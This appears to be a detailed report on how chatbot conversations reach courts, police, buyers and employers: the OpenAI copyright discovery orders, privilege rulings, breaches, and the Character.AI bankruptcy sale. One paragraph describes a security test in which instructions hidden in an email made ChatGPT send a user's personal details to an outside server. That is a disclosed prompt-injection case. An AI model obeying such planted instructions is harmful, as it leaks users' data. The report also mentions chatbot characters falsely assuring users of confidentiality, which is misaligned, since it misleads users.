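A company that expects a lawsuit normally has a duty, known as a legal hold, to stop destroying relevant records even before a judge orders it to. OpenAI went on deleting chats on its usual schedule, and in January 2025 the publishers asked Wang to intervene. She refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May OpenAI still had not said whether it would do this voluntarily.

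On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be ..." (Wang 2025, *Order*), even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. She declined to reconsider a few days later, and on 26 June Judge Stein left the order in force over OpenAI's objections.

OpenAI's continuing duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved on 9 October. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, by Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, reports that OpenAI could delete new chats normally again but had to keep most of what it had already set aside. The agreement excluded chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also required OpenAI to keep preserving data for accounts that the parties identified by internet domain.

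OpenAI said in an October 2025 update to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that it was still storing some user data from April to September 2025. Only a small, audited legal and security team could open the data, and only to meet legal obligations. OpenAI did not say when the storage would end. The data probably starts in April because OpenAI takes up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat, so a chat deleted in mid-April could still have been on its systems when Wang issued her order.

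Suppose the woman with the blood test had deleted her ferritin chat on 1 June 2025. OpenAI would normally have erased it by 1 July, but under the hold the company should have moved it to separate storage. If she lived in Chicago, the chat could remain there. If she lived in Spain, OpenAI would no longer have had to keep it after the October agreement.

The hold covered more types of account than the sample of chats that OpenAI later had to hand over.

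| Account | Covered by the 2025 hold | Included in the 20 million chats |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team (now Business) | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No | No |
| API, ordinary terms | Yes | No |
| API, zero data retention | No | No |

The last type escaped because OpenAI had stored nothing that it could preserve.

### Twenty million chats

The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion chats and then asked for 120 million. They eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, but reserved the right to ask for more. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the random sample covers December 2022 to November 2024.

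In October 2025 the publishers and OpenAI disputed whether OpenAI had agreed to hand over the whole sample or only to search it for relevant chats. On 7 November Wang ordered OpenAI to de-identify all 20 million chats and hand them over, and on 3 December she refused to reconsider. Judge Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026.

He relied on the reduced sample size, the de-identification, and a protective order restricting how the parties may use evidence, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The Times and the other publishers had described the protective order in a letter to Wang. They wrote that if OpenAI marked the chats as confidential, only a select group of people bound by strict rules could see them (News Plaintiffs, 2025). The publishers also asked for access through a secure remote system.

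The court papers put the total number of chats OpenAI retained at "tens of billions". If that means between 20 billion and 100 billion, the sample is a small share of the whole:

20 million ÷ 20 billion = 0.1%, or one chat in 1,000

20 million ÷ 100 billion = 0.02%, or one chat in 5,000

The chance that the sample includes a particular person is much higher, because many people have had hundreds of chats. For somebody with 1,000 retained chats, the chance that at least one is in the sample is:

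1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 63%

1 − (1 − 0.0002)^1,000 ≈ 18%

Both figures are probably too low for someone whose chats all date from the sampled period, because the total includes later chats, which could not have been selected.

### Were the judges right to order all of them?

OpenAI's best argument was that de-identified conversations could still contain sensitive information. In a December 2025 memorandum, OpenAI (2025) explained that its process removed names, contact details and numeric identifiers but was not designed to remove medical details, source code or trading strategies. OpenAI also complained of a double standard, because Wang had refused to make the *Times* hand over its own logs from an AI tool. The newspaper was protecting those logs partly as journalists' confidential material. Unlike the *Times*, ChatGPT's users had to rely on OpenAI to argue for their privacy in court.

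The publishers called the privacy argument a pretext and said existing safeguards addressed the concern. OpenAI relied on a 2010 appeal ruling, *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, which criticised a judge for ordering the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped calls without first limiting them to relevant ones. Stein found the comparison weak because investigators had recorded those calls secretly, while users had given their chats to OpenAI voluntarily. That difference is real but limited, because users who send OpenAI a medical question have not thereby chosen to share it with a newspaper's lawyers.

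The dispute over relevance began with the publishers' estimate that between 0.001% and 0.006% of chats related to their works, or 200 to 1,200 chats in a sample of 20 million. OpenAI argued that it should not have to hand over the rest. The publishers said they had not conceded that the rest were irrelevant, and cited OpenAI's research suggesting that 14% to 24% of users looked for information about people, current events, products and recipes.

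Wang accepted that ordinary chats mattered too, because OpenAI argues, as part of its defence, that people mostly use ChatGPT for purposes unrelated to the publishers' work. This seems right, since OpenAI can hardly rely on the general pattern of use and then object when its opponents want to examine it.

Even relevant evidence can be out of proportion to what a case needs. OpenAI proposed handing over only the chats that software found to share sequences of words with the publishers' articles. It would have run classifiers on the rest to measure how people used ChatGPT, so that nobody on the other side needed to read them. Stein replied that OpenAI had identified no case requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome method.

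Data Privacy and Security Insider points out a weakness in OpenAI's plan. The side that controls the search also controls what counts as a match, and the other side may be unable to check what the search missed. A neutral expert could have dealt with this by running both sides' searches on the full sample and releasing only the matches, plus a small random selection to test for errors. That would have exposed far fewer chats, though it would have taken time and required the parties to agree on an expert.

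OpenAI isn't the only company whose users' conversations have been sought in a lawsuit. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a copyright case in California, the court settled on a sample of five million Claude prompts and replies. OpenAI argues that the judge there never had to weigh users' objections because Anthropic had offered to hand over its sample.

### The other 88 million, and where the case stands

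OpenAI handed over the 20 million chats on 15 December 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly 950 per chat. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026. Redacting enough to protect every user can evidently leave too little text for the court to use.

This account comes from a July motion in which the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the evidence. They allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order, including more than a million selected for the sample, and replaced those with others. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. If the allegation is true, a user who deleted a chat in the summer of 2025 can't assume that the hold preserved it, despite OpenAI's public statements that it had to keep such chats.

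The publishers learned that OpenAI held two further collections, of 78 million and 10 million chats. On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered it to hand over both. She told the parties to agree on a way to de-identify the logs and "protect any users' privacy", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases. The parties were due to discuss the details at a confidential conference that Friday (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*).

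Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the 88 million chats predate a filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT repeating protected books and articles. They may therefore contain more copying than later chats. On the same estimate of the total, they would make up about 0.09% to 0.44% of retained chats.

The larger collection, of 78 million chats, is an example of the de-identified copies that can outlast a deleted chat. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI had assembled and de-identified it for an internal project by June 2023. In May 2026 OpenAI said that the publishers had been able to inspect the collection since April 2025. The publishers replied that OpenAI had spent months resisting a request for it.

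OpenAI rejects the accusations. In its August response, it accuses the publishers of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's summary, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

In September both sides asked Stein to decide the main question, whether training on copyrighted work is "fair use", without a trial. OpenAI now relies on the sample of 20 million chats that it had fought to withhold. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions in the sample, or about one in 833,000 chats. The publishers say that deletions and substitutions distorted the sample, and they want the court to bar OpenAI from using it. Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside organisations on 6 November but had not decided the fair-use question by mid-November.

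### What police and other governments can request

Criminal investigators usually want a particular person's records. In the United States, their powers come mainly from the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which Congress wrote with email and rented computer storage in mind. The table shows how the law usually applies to a large American provider.

| Instrument | Who approves it | What it can usually reach |
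|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A prosecutor, agency or grand jury, often without a judge | Name, contact and payment details, login times, internet addresses |
| Court order for records | A judge, if specific facts suggest the records are relevant | More detailed account records, but not normally the text of chats |
| Search warrant | A judge, if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime | Prompts, replies and uploaded files |
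| Emergency request | The provider, which can refuse | Whatever it believes may help prevent death or serious injury |
| Foreign request | A foreign authority, often with an American court's help | Depends on the treaty or agreement |

As written, the act lets investigators obtain some stored content without a warrant. But in 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution requires a warrant for the content of emails, and large providers now generally insist on one. OpenAI's published policy in 2025 required a warrant or its equivalent for chats.

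Nobody has fully settled how the 1986 act applies to chatbots. The act covers services that let people send communications to others and services that store or process data for the public. A chatbot fits the second description better because the user asks a computer to process text. If a court decided that chatbots fit neither description, users would lose the act's limits on disclosure, although the Constitution might still require a warrant.

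The act also lets investigators tell a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable once, while they apply for a warrant. They don't need a judge to make this request, and the user usually doesn't hear about it. If the woman deleted her chat a day after the request arrived, the provider would still have a copy.

Police can seek a warrant to identify the person who typed a particular prompt. In October 2025 *Forbes* reported what it described as the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data. A suspected administrator of child abuse sites had told an undercover agent online about some harmless prompts he had given ChatGPT, and investigators asked OpenAI for records of the person who had typed them. They had enough other evidence to identify their suspect, but the method could work for any sufficiently distinctive prompt. A warrant for everyone who asked about a common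 poison would be much harder to justify, because it would expose many people with innocent reasons for asking.

Foreign police traditionally send a request through their own government to the US Justice Department, which can take months. The UK and Australia have agreements that let their authorities approach American companies directly in serious cases, as long as the authorities aren't targeting Americans. Since 18 August 2026, an EU regulation has also let authorities in most member states send orders directly to a provider's representative elsewhere in the EU. The provider normally has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency. A judge or court must approve any order for content, and such orders are generally available only for offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years.

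Private litigants have less power than police to obtain data from another person's provider. The Stored Communications Act has no exception for civil subpoenas, so American courts have generally refused to let litigants use them to get the content of emails from the company that hosts them. A husband in a divorce case would instead ask the court to make his wife hand over her own chats. Deleting them once she expects the case could count as destroying evidence. The *Times* case was different because the publishers were suing OpenAI itself.

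Chats often reach court without the provider's help. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) summarises a *Washington Post* investigation that found a dozen recent proceedings with chatbot logs in the public record. In many of them, investigators took the transcripts from the user's device.

### What the request counts leave out

OpenAI reports government requests every six months and separates requests for content from requests for other account data. For the second half of 2024, it reported 71 requests and disclosed information about 132 accounts. A user was therefore very unlikely to be the subject of a request in that period, though the figures are too old to describe the present.

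Google was receiving more than 200,000 requests for user data worldwide every six months in 2024. It publishes only combined totals for Gemini, Gmail, Search, YouTube and its other services, so people outside the company can't tell how many requests concerned chats. OpenAI and Anthropic earn almost all their money from AI, so a total from either company is close to the number of requests involving its models, though it may combine the chatbot with the API.

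A low count can also be misleading. The order for 20 million chats came from a civil case, so it doesn't appear in a report on government requests. A single request can cover several accounts or years of conversations. Users would learn more from transparency reports if providers listed civil orders, the number of accounts affected, and how often they handed over the text of chats.

### When a provider contacts the police itself

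A provider may report a user without receiving a request. American law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. OpenAI sent 75,027 such reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the first half of 2024. The increase doesn't measure a change in the amount of abuse, because OpenAI's user numbers, image features and detection methods were all changing.

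Companies have more discretion over whether to report threats of violence. In August 2025 OpenAI said its systems sent chats about harming other people to a small team of reviewers, who could refer a case to the police if they saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It said it wasn't referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. Google's policies allow it to give information to a government agency if it reasonably believes this could prevent a death or serious injury.

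A shooting in Canada brought scrutiny to OpenAI's threshold for alerting the police. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. *The Wall Street Journal* reported later that month that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its systems flagged conversations about gun violence. Staff had discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, but the company decided that the chats did not show a credible and imminent plan. It contacted the police only after the attack.

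OpenAI then told the Canadian government that it had made its criteria more flexible, so that reviewers could refer a case even if the user had not discussed a target, a method and a time. It said it would have reported the account under the new criteria.

The case doesn't establish that the old threshold was too high, because it can't show how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone. Novelists write about shootings, and teenagers say violent things they don't mean. An unnecessary police visit can be dangerous, especially for somebody in a mental health crisis. But OpenAI had already judged this account serious enough to ban, and a ban alone does little to protect a potential victim. A reasonable rule would require a senior reviewer to consider a police referral whenever the company bans somebody for planning or encouraging violence, and to record the reasons for the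 decision.

Providers could also publish how many users they refer and how many of those referrals the police find useful. Without such figures, the public can't judge whether a lower threshold catches more attackers or mainly sends the police to harmless people.

### Are chats about a legal problem privileged?

People often ask a chatbot the questions they would otherwise ask a lawyer. In the United States, attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. A separate rule, the work-product doctrine, protects material prepared for a lawsuit. On 10 February 2026, two federal judges considered how these rules apply to chatbots and reached different results.

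In *United States v. Heppner*, a financier facing fraud charges had used Claude to write reports about his possible defence. He already had lawyers, but they hadn't told him to do it. FBI agents found about thirty of the documents when they searched his home. Judge Jed Rakoff in New York allowed prosecutors to use them.

In his written opinion a week later, Rakoff reasoned that Claude isn't a lawyer and that Heppner couldn't reasonably expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on chats and disclose data to the authorities. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards didn't make them privileged. They weren't work product either, since he had created them on his own initiative. Rakoff suggested the answer might have been different if the lawyers had told him to use Claude.

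In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman in Michigan was suing her former employer without a lawyer, and the company demanded records of how she had used ChatGPT to prepare her case. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused the demand because the material was her work product. A person normally loses that protection only by revealing the material to an opponent, or in a way that makes it likely to reach one. Patti regarded ChatGPT as a tool and not a person, so she did not lose the protection by typing into it. In March a magistrate judge in Colorado also protected the AI-assisted work of a man representing himself, in *Morgan v. V2X*, though she restricted his use of AI tools on the other side's confidential documents.

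The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the two people were in different positions. Warner was acting as her own lawyer, so the judge could treat her preparation as legal work. Heppner had lawyers but was working without their instructions. Still, the federal rule for civil cases protects material prepared "by or for" a party, which doesn't obviously require a lawyer to be involved. A person with a lawyer in a civil case could therefore reasonably ask a later court to follow *Warner*.

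Rakoff's point about confidentiality is the least convincing part of his opinion. Email companies can also disclose messages when the law requires it, yet an email to a lawyer normally remains privileged. His other reason for denying attorney–client privilege, that Heppner was not communicating with a lawyer, was enough by itself. Opting out of training might therefore help someone argue that a chat was confidential, but the chat still wouldn't be with a lawyer. It is safer for anyone with a lawyer to ask them before typing the facts of a case into a chatbot.

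### Proposals for an AI privilege

Sam Altman argued in 2025 that conversations with an AI should be protected much like those with a doctor, lawyer or therapist. He pointed out that young people in particular were using ChatGPT as a therapist, and that OpenAI could have to produce those chats in a lawsuit. Later that year, the historian Nils Gilman proposed an "AI interaction privilege", with exceptions such as threats of serious harm.

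Congress could create a privilege for conversations with chatbots, and federal courts can also recognise new privileges. In 1996 the Supreme Court recognised one for psychotherapists in *Jaffee v. Redmond*, reasoning that patients would not speak openly if they feared disclosure. Some people who tell a chatbot about an addiction or an abusive partner would also hold back if they feared disclosure. But the Court also relied on the fact that every state already protected therapy in some form, and the case involved licensed professionals who owe duties to their patients. A chatbot is not licensed, and its provider may be using the conversation for training.

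A privilege for every chat would also be too broad. It would protect a fraudster's request for help with fake invoices as well as a patient's question about depression, and it might let a provider withhold evidence of its own wrongdoing by citing its users' privacy. OpenAI has an obvious interest in such a privilege because it is defending several lawsuits that depend on chat logs.

A narrower law could protect conversations in which people seek medical, psychological or legal help, and let the user, not the provider, waive the protection. It would need an exception for planned crimes, and another that lets courts study de-identified samples under strict controls when the provider is on trial. Judges would still have to decide which chats qualified. A single conversation can cover a blood test, a divorce and a recipe, so someone would have to read it to separate the privileged parts.

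## Shared links, breaches, connected services and the sale of a provider

A conversation can also reach strangers without a court order. Users publish chats by accident, companies leave databases unsecured, and browser extensions copy what people type. A bankrupt provider may sell its users' chats along with the rest of its business.

### What a share button publishes

At the end of July 2025, *Fast Company* reported that a Google search brought up nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations, some of them about addiction or abuse. The users had pressed "Share" and ticked a box marked "Make this chat discoverable", which had smaller print about search engines underneath. OpenAI removed the box within days and worked to get the pages out of search results. By then a researcher had collected nearly 100,000 shared chats, according to the news site 404 Media.

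A share button puts a copy of the chat on a web page that anyone with the address can open. In ChatGPT in 2025, the copy included everything up to the moment of sharing but no later messages. If the woman with the blood test sent her sister a link to the advice about iron tablets, her sister could scroll up and read an earlier question about heavy periods.

In August 2025 *Forbes* found more than 370,000 Grok conversations in Google's results. xAI hadn't warned users that search engines could list a chat once they pressed "Share". The next month *Forbes* found just under 600 from Claude, although Anthropic said it blocked search engines from reading those pages. Blocking doesn't stop Google from listing an address it finds elsewhere, such as in a forum post. The site's owner has to add a separate "noindex" instruction to keep a page out of the results.

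Deleting a chat may not remove its public page. It is safer to delete the link itself, which ChatGPT lists under Settings > Data controls, and open the address in a private browser window to check that it no longer works. Deleting the link doesn't remove copies other people have saved, and a search engine may show an extract until it revisits the page. Someone who wants to share one answer can paste it into a message instead.

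### Open databases and browser extensions

In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat text and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it. Wiz didn't establish how many users the entries came from or whether anyone else had found them first. DeepSeek's users had no setting that would have revealed the mistake, and could only have limited the damage by typing less or deleting old chats.

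The risk is greater with a wrapper app, which forwards messages to another company's model and often keeps its own log. In early 2026, 404 Media reported that a researcher could access about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI because the app's developer, Codeway, had misconfigured its database. The app offered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but nobody had broken into those companies' systems. Users could have found the developer's name in the app store and read its privacy policy, but reading it would not have revealed that the database was exposed.

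A browser extension can copy a chat even when the user goes directly to the provider's website. In December 2025 Koi Security, a company that examines extensions, reported that Urban VPN Proxy was collecting conversations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and several other chatbots. The extension had about six million users on Chrome, and the publisher's related extensions brought the total above eight million. People had installed it to hide their location from websites. An update in July 2025 added code that copied each prompt and reply inside the browser, where encryption in transit gives no protection.

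The publisher's privacy policy mentioned the collection of AI prompts, but Chrome updates extensions automatically, so someone who had installed this one in 2024 had little reason to read the policy again. The collection also continued when the VPN was switched off. A user can look for extensions with permission to "read and change all your data on all websites", remove any she doesn't need, and keep a separate browser profile without extensions for sensitive chats.

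### When an assistant uses other accounts

On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, and can start some of these tasks without a new request.

Suppose the woman asks a Dot to book a follow-up appointment and order iron tablets. The Dot emails the clinic and places an order with an online pharmacy. Her email company now has the message in her "Sent" folder, the clinic has a copy, and the pharmacy has a record of what she bought and where she lives. Each keeps its records under its own terms, even if she deletes the chat in ChatGPT. A promise by OpenAI not to train on the chat doesn't bind the pharmacy.

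The assistant's operator usually keeps a connection working by storing a token, a digital key that gives access to the other account without the password. In August 2025 attackers stole tokens from Drift, a sales chatbot owned by the company Salesloft, and used them to copy customer records from organisations' Salesforce accounts without needing their passwords. Google's security researchers estimated that the theft could have affected more than 700 organisations.

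A malicious message can also cause an assistant to send data to the wrong person. In September 2025 the security company Radware described a test in which it hid instructions in an email to a Gmail account connected to ChatGPT. When the user asked ChatGPT to research her inbox, it followed the hidden instructions and sent personal details to Radware's server. OpenAI had fixed the fault before Radware published, and neither company reported any victims.

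Before connecting an account, a user should check whether the assistant can read all of it or only part, and whether it will show her a message before sending it. She can later remove the connection in both the chatbot's settings and the other account's security page. That prevents future access but doesn't recall anything already sent.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, plans to transfer its adult users' chats to a new owner by the end of 2026. Its parent company, Character Technologies, filed in Delaware on 12 October for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company sell its assets under court supervision. The company told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that their information "continues to be protected under our Privacy Policy" and reminded them they could export their data or delete their accounts.

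In November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the first bidder for the platform, at $10 million. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the bidder was incorporated only the day before. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge insisted on disclosure. The backer is Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

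Character.AI's signed sale contract required a court order allowing chats and account data to move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that Character.AI's assurances to the buyer about privacy and consent would lapse when the sale closed. The buyer made no privacy or safety commitments for after the sale.

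On 23 November, 42 attorneys general objected to the planned auction. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) reports more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The data includes conversations about self-harm and eating disorders with characters posing as therapists and doctors, as well as IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI gave to users it had flagged. Under the proposed terms, the buyer could resell the data and wouldn't have to honour requests to delete it.

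Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, Character.ai denied that it was selling user data "to a data buyer". It said chats would move with the platform so that people could keep using their accounts, but the accounts and data of users under 18 would not. Disney is separately paying $20 million, partly for a licence that covers some of the technology but no user data.

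The exclusion of minors improves on the November terms, but it may leave gaps. The attorneys general had asked the court to protect chats that users "created when they were minors", but the company's statement covers only the accounts of people who are under 18 now. A 19-year-old's account could contain three years of chats created before they turned 18. The exclusion may also miss children who gave a false age.

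The court plans to hear the case on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around 31 December.

### How bankruptcy law treats a promise of privacy

American bankruptcy law gives some weight to a promise of confidentiality, but a court can override the promise. Congress added the main rule in 2005, after the bankrupt retailer Toysmart tried to sell customer details it had promised never to share.

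How section 363(b)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code restricts a sale of personal data depends on the privacy policy in force when the company filed for bankruptcy. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) explains that the section adds no special restriction if the policy didn't prohibit transferring personally identifiable information to unaffiliated companies. If the policy did prohibit such transfers, the company can still sell the data in a way that is consistent with the policy. For any other sale, a consumer privacy ombudsman must examine the sale and a judge must approve it after a hearing. The judge must also find that nobody has shown the sale would break another law.

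Character.AI argued that it didn't need an ombudsman because its privacy policy allowed the transfer. A version of the policy from August 2025 had a "Business Transfers" clause that let the company disclose "certain information" in a sale of its assets. But the attorneys general quote another line from the policy, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, called the policy ambiguous. The Trustee also wanted to know how the policy had changed, since Character.AI had updated it on 1 July 2026 while looking for a buyer (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*).

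The two clauses are easier to reconcile under California's privacy act than in ordinary English, because the act doesn't count a transfer as a "sale" if the buyer takes over all or part of a business, including through bankruptcy, and uses the data consistently with the act. This exception helps explain why the company stresses that the platform will continue. It also means that Californians' right to opt out of the sale of their data probably wouldn't keep their chats out of the deal.

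The judge at first only encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman, but by 18 November he had ordered that one be appointed. Nguyen (2026) announced in *Keeping Kids Safe*, for Oregon's Department of Justice, that the Trustee had chosen Lucy Thompson, a data privacy specialist. Thompson can recommend conditions, but only the judge can impose them.

The chatbot's own assurances probably have little legal effect under section 363, because the section concerns the company's policy, and a sentence generated for one user is hardly a policy. In the Trustee's filing, a character's output describes it as "a safe, confidential space" that won't share anything without permission. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) recounts a similar promise that a "therapist" character made to consumer groups testing the service. Users therefore can't rely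 on a chatbot to tell them whether a chat is confidential, though state officials could still use such replies as evidence that the company misled people.

It isn't clear how far the new owner would have to follow the old policy. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Smalley in October that the buyer would be bound by it unless users agreed to a change. The contract signed two weeks later didn't commit the buyer to this, and it required that the court order impose no duties the buyer hadn't accepted. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI is also asking to sell its assets "free and clear" of earlier claims, which would make it harder to sue the buyer over what happened before the sale.

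The judge could require the buyer to follow the old policy as a condition of the sale. Smirks and Pangs might then withdraw, but the company has a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings. The sale of the genetic testing company 23andMe is a precedent, because its buyer agreed in 2025 to keep the company's privacy policy and let customers delete their data.

### Should the chats move without asking?

The company's best argument for moving the chats to the buyer is that many users want to keep them. Someone who has spent two years building a story with a character would lose it if the chats weren't moved. If no buyer had wanted to run the platform, the company would have closed it.

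That argument doesn't cover people who have stopped using the service. According to the Trustee's filing, Character.AI has about 12 million monthly users worldwide. Even if all of them were American and had one account each, at least nine million of the 21 million American accounts would have gone unused that month. Saubestre proposes that users should have to opt in before their data goes to a buyer. The new owner could ask people when they next log in and delete the chats of anyone who hasn't agreed within a year. A buyer that mainly wants to run the platform would lose little.

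Jones wants the court to go further and pause the sale until it knows whether Character.AI had the right to collect the data used to train its models. The sale includes those models, and excluding minors' accounts doesn't remove what the models have already learned from minors' chats. But the company told the court that it was short of money and couldn't support a much longer process. A long pause could end with the company closing, which wouldn't by itself settle what happened to the data.

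An adult user who doesn't want the new owner to have her chats should export anything she wants to keep and delete her account well before 31 December, because the company may need time to clear its systems and the buyer may not honour a later request. She should also ask for written confirmation of the deletion. Users of other chatbots can check the privacy policy for a section on "business transfers" or "corporate events". OpenAI and Anthropic both had such clauses in 2025.

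## Accounts at work and school, and access through an API

Character.AI's users had only a privacy policy to rely on when the company was put up for sale. But an organisation that buys a chatbot for its staff or students signs a contract with the provider in place of the consumer terms. A provider may therefore train on a question typed into a personal account but not on the same question typed into a company account, even though the same model answers both.

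Under European law, the organisation is normally the controller of these chats, and the provider is a processor acting on its instructions. Anthropic describes its role for business customers this way. According to OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*, while someone is signed in to an account that an organisation manages, the organisation's internal policies and its agreement with OpenAI apply instead of OpenAI's consumer terms and privacy policy. An employee has to ask an administrator for copies.

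Providers have a commercial reason to offer organisations better terms than they offer consumers. A hospital or law firm could hardly send its files to a company that would train on them. It also has lawyers to negotiate the terms, while a consumer can only accept them or leave.

### What the business plans promise

| Plan and date of rules | Training by default | How long the provider keeps chats | What administrators can obtain |
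|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Business (May to November 2026) | No | Until deletion, then normally up to 30 days | Chats, according to the terms, but help pages conflict |
| ChatGPT Enterprise (May to November 2026) | No | Until deletion, or a limit of at least 90 days set by the owner | Chats, files and activity |
| Claude Team (2026) | No | Until deletion, then normally up to 30 days | Chats, through an export |
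| Claude Enterprise (2026) | No | Indefinitely, or a limit of at least 30 days set by the owner | Chats and files, through an export or API |
| Gemini in Google Workspace (2025) | No | 18 months in the Gemini app, or 3 or 36 if the administrator chooses | Chats in the Gemini app, through Google's Vault search tool |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (2026) | No | As the organisation's retention policies require | Prompts and replies, through search and audit tools |

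ChatGPT Edu, the plan for universities, also excludes chats from training by default and gives administrators access to them. The 90-day minimum for Enterprise comes from OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance* (2025), which the company updated in May 2026. The information in the Gemini row is the oldest, so Workspace users may want to confirm it with an administrator.

The organisation, not the employee, decides whether to allow training. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid the company to train on customers' content, but its *Service Specific Terms* let a customer allow training by turning on "Development Partner Mode". ChatGPT administrators can also choose to share members' data with OpenAI. An employee who has refused training in her personal account therefore can't assume her employer has done the same.

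A retention limit may not cover every chat. Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans* explains that the period for a Claude chat starts with its most recent activity. Under a 30-day limit, a chat last used on 1 March would be deleted after 31 March. If the employee had put it in a project, however, it would follow the project's limit, and projects last indefinitely unless an owner sets one. Feedback has a separate period of five years, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*

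One question to Microsoft 365 Copilot can fall under two sets of terms. When an answer requires information from the web, Copilot turns the prompt into a few search words and sends them to Bing without the user's or organisation's identifiers. Microsoft acts as a controller for that search, not as the customer's processor. If an employee asks whether a client is in financial trouble, the client's name could go to Bing under terms that the employer didn't negotiate.

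Anthropic may also handle Copilot prompts. In January 2026 it became a Microsoft subprocessor, a company that processes data on Microsoft's behalf. Microsoft turned on Anthropic's models by default for most commercial customers but left them off in the EU and the UK.

### What an administrator can see

Depending on the plan, the settings and local law, the administrator of a managed ChatGPT account may be able to read prompts, uploaded files and replies, and see when and on which device someone signed in. In an Enterprise workspace, only an owner can create the credentials that give access to sensitive compliance data, so an ordinary IT administrator may not have that access.

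Claude's ordinary audit logs cover 180 days and identify chats by number, without titles or text. But the organisation's "Primary Owner" can export the prompts and replies, according to the same Anthropic help page. Enterprise customers can also send chats and files automatically to their own monitoring software, according to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*.

Microsoft gives organisations some of the most detailed tools for reviewing employees' conversations. It stores Copilot prompts and replies in the employee's mailbox, where authorised staff can search for them as evidence, prevent their deletion and export them. An organisation can also turn on policies that detect risky or "unethical" use. Some of these tools replace usernames with pseudonyms at first, and staff need a particular role to read the text in Microsoft's activity reports.

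Universities can use the same tools. The University of Wisconsin-Stevens Point tells users on its help page *Microsoft 365 Copilot* that Copilot logs their interactions for auditing.

A personal ChatGPT account opened with a work email address can become a managed one. The employer may later claim the address's domain and gain control over the account's data, which could include old chats. OpenAI may also tell the employer that the account exists, according to a passage of its privacy policy recorded by ConductAtlas. It is safer to open a personal account with a personal address.

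### OpenAI's change of May 2026

On 28 May 2026 ConductAtlas recorded new wording on OpenAI's business privacy page. Previously, only users could view their own conversations, and each user controlled whether those conversations were kept. Under the new wording, administrators can "view, access, export, and delete" members' conversations and control how long the workspace keeps them.

OpenAI also added a reason for keeping deleted chats for more than 30 days. It previously allowed this only when the law required it, but can now do so when "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm", with no maximum period.

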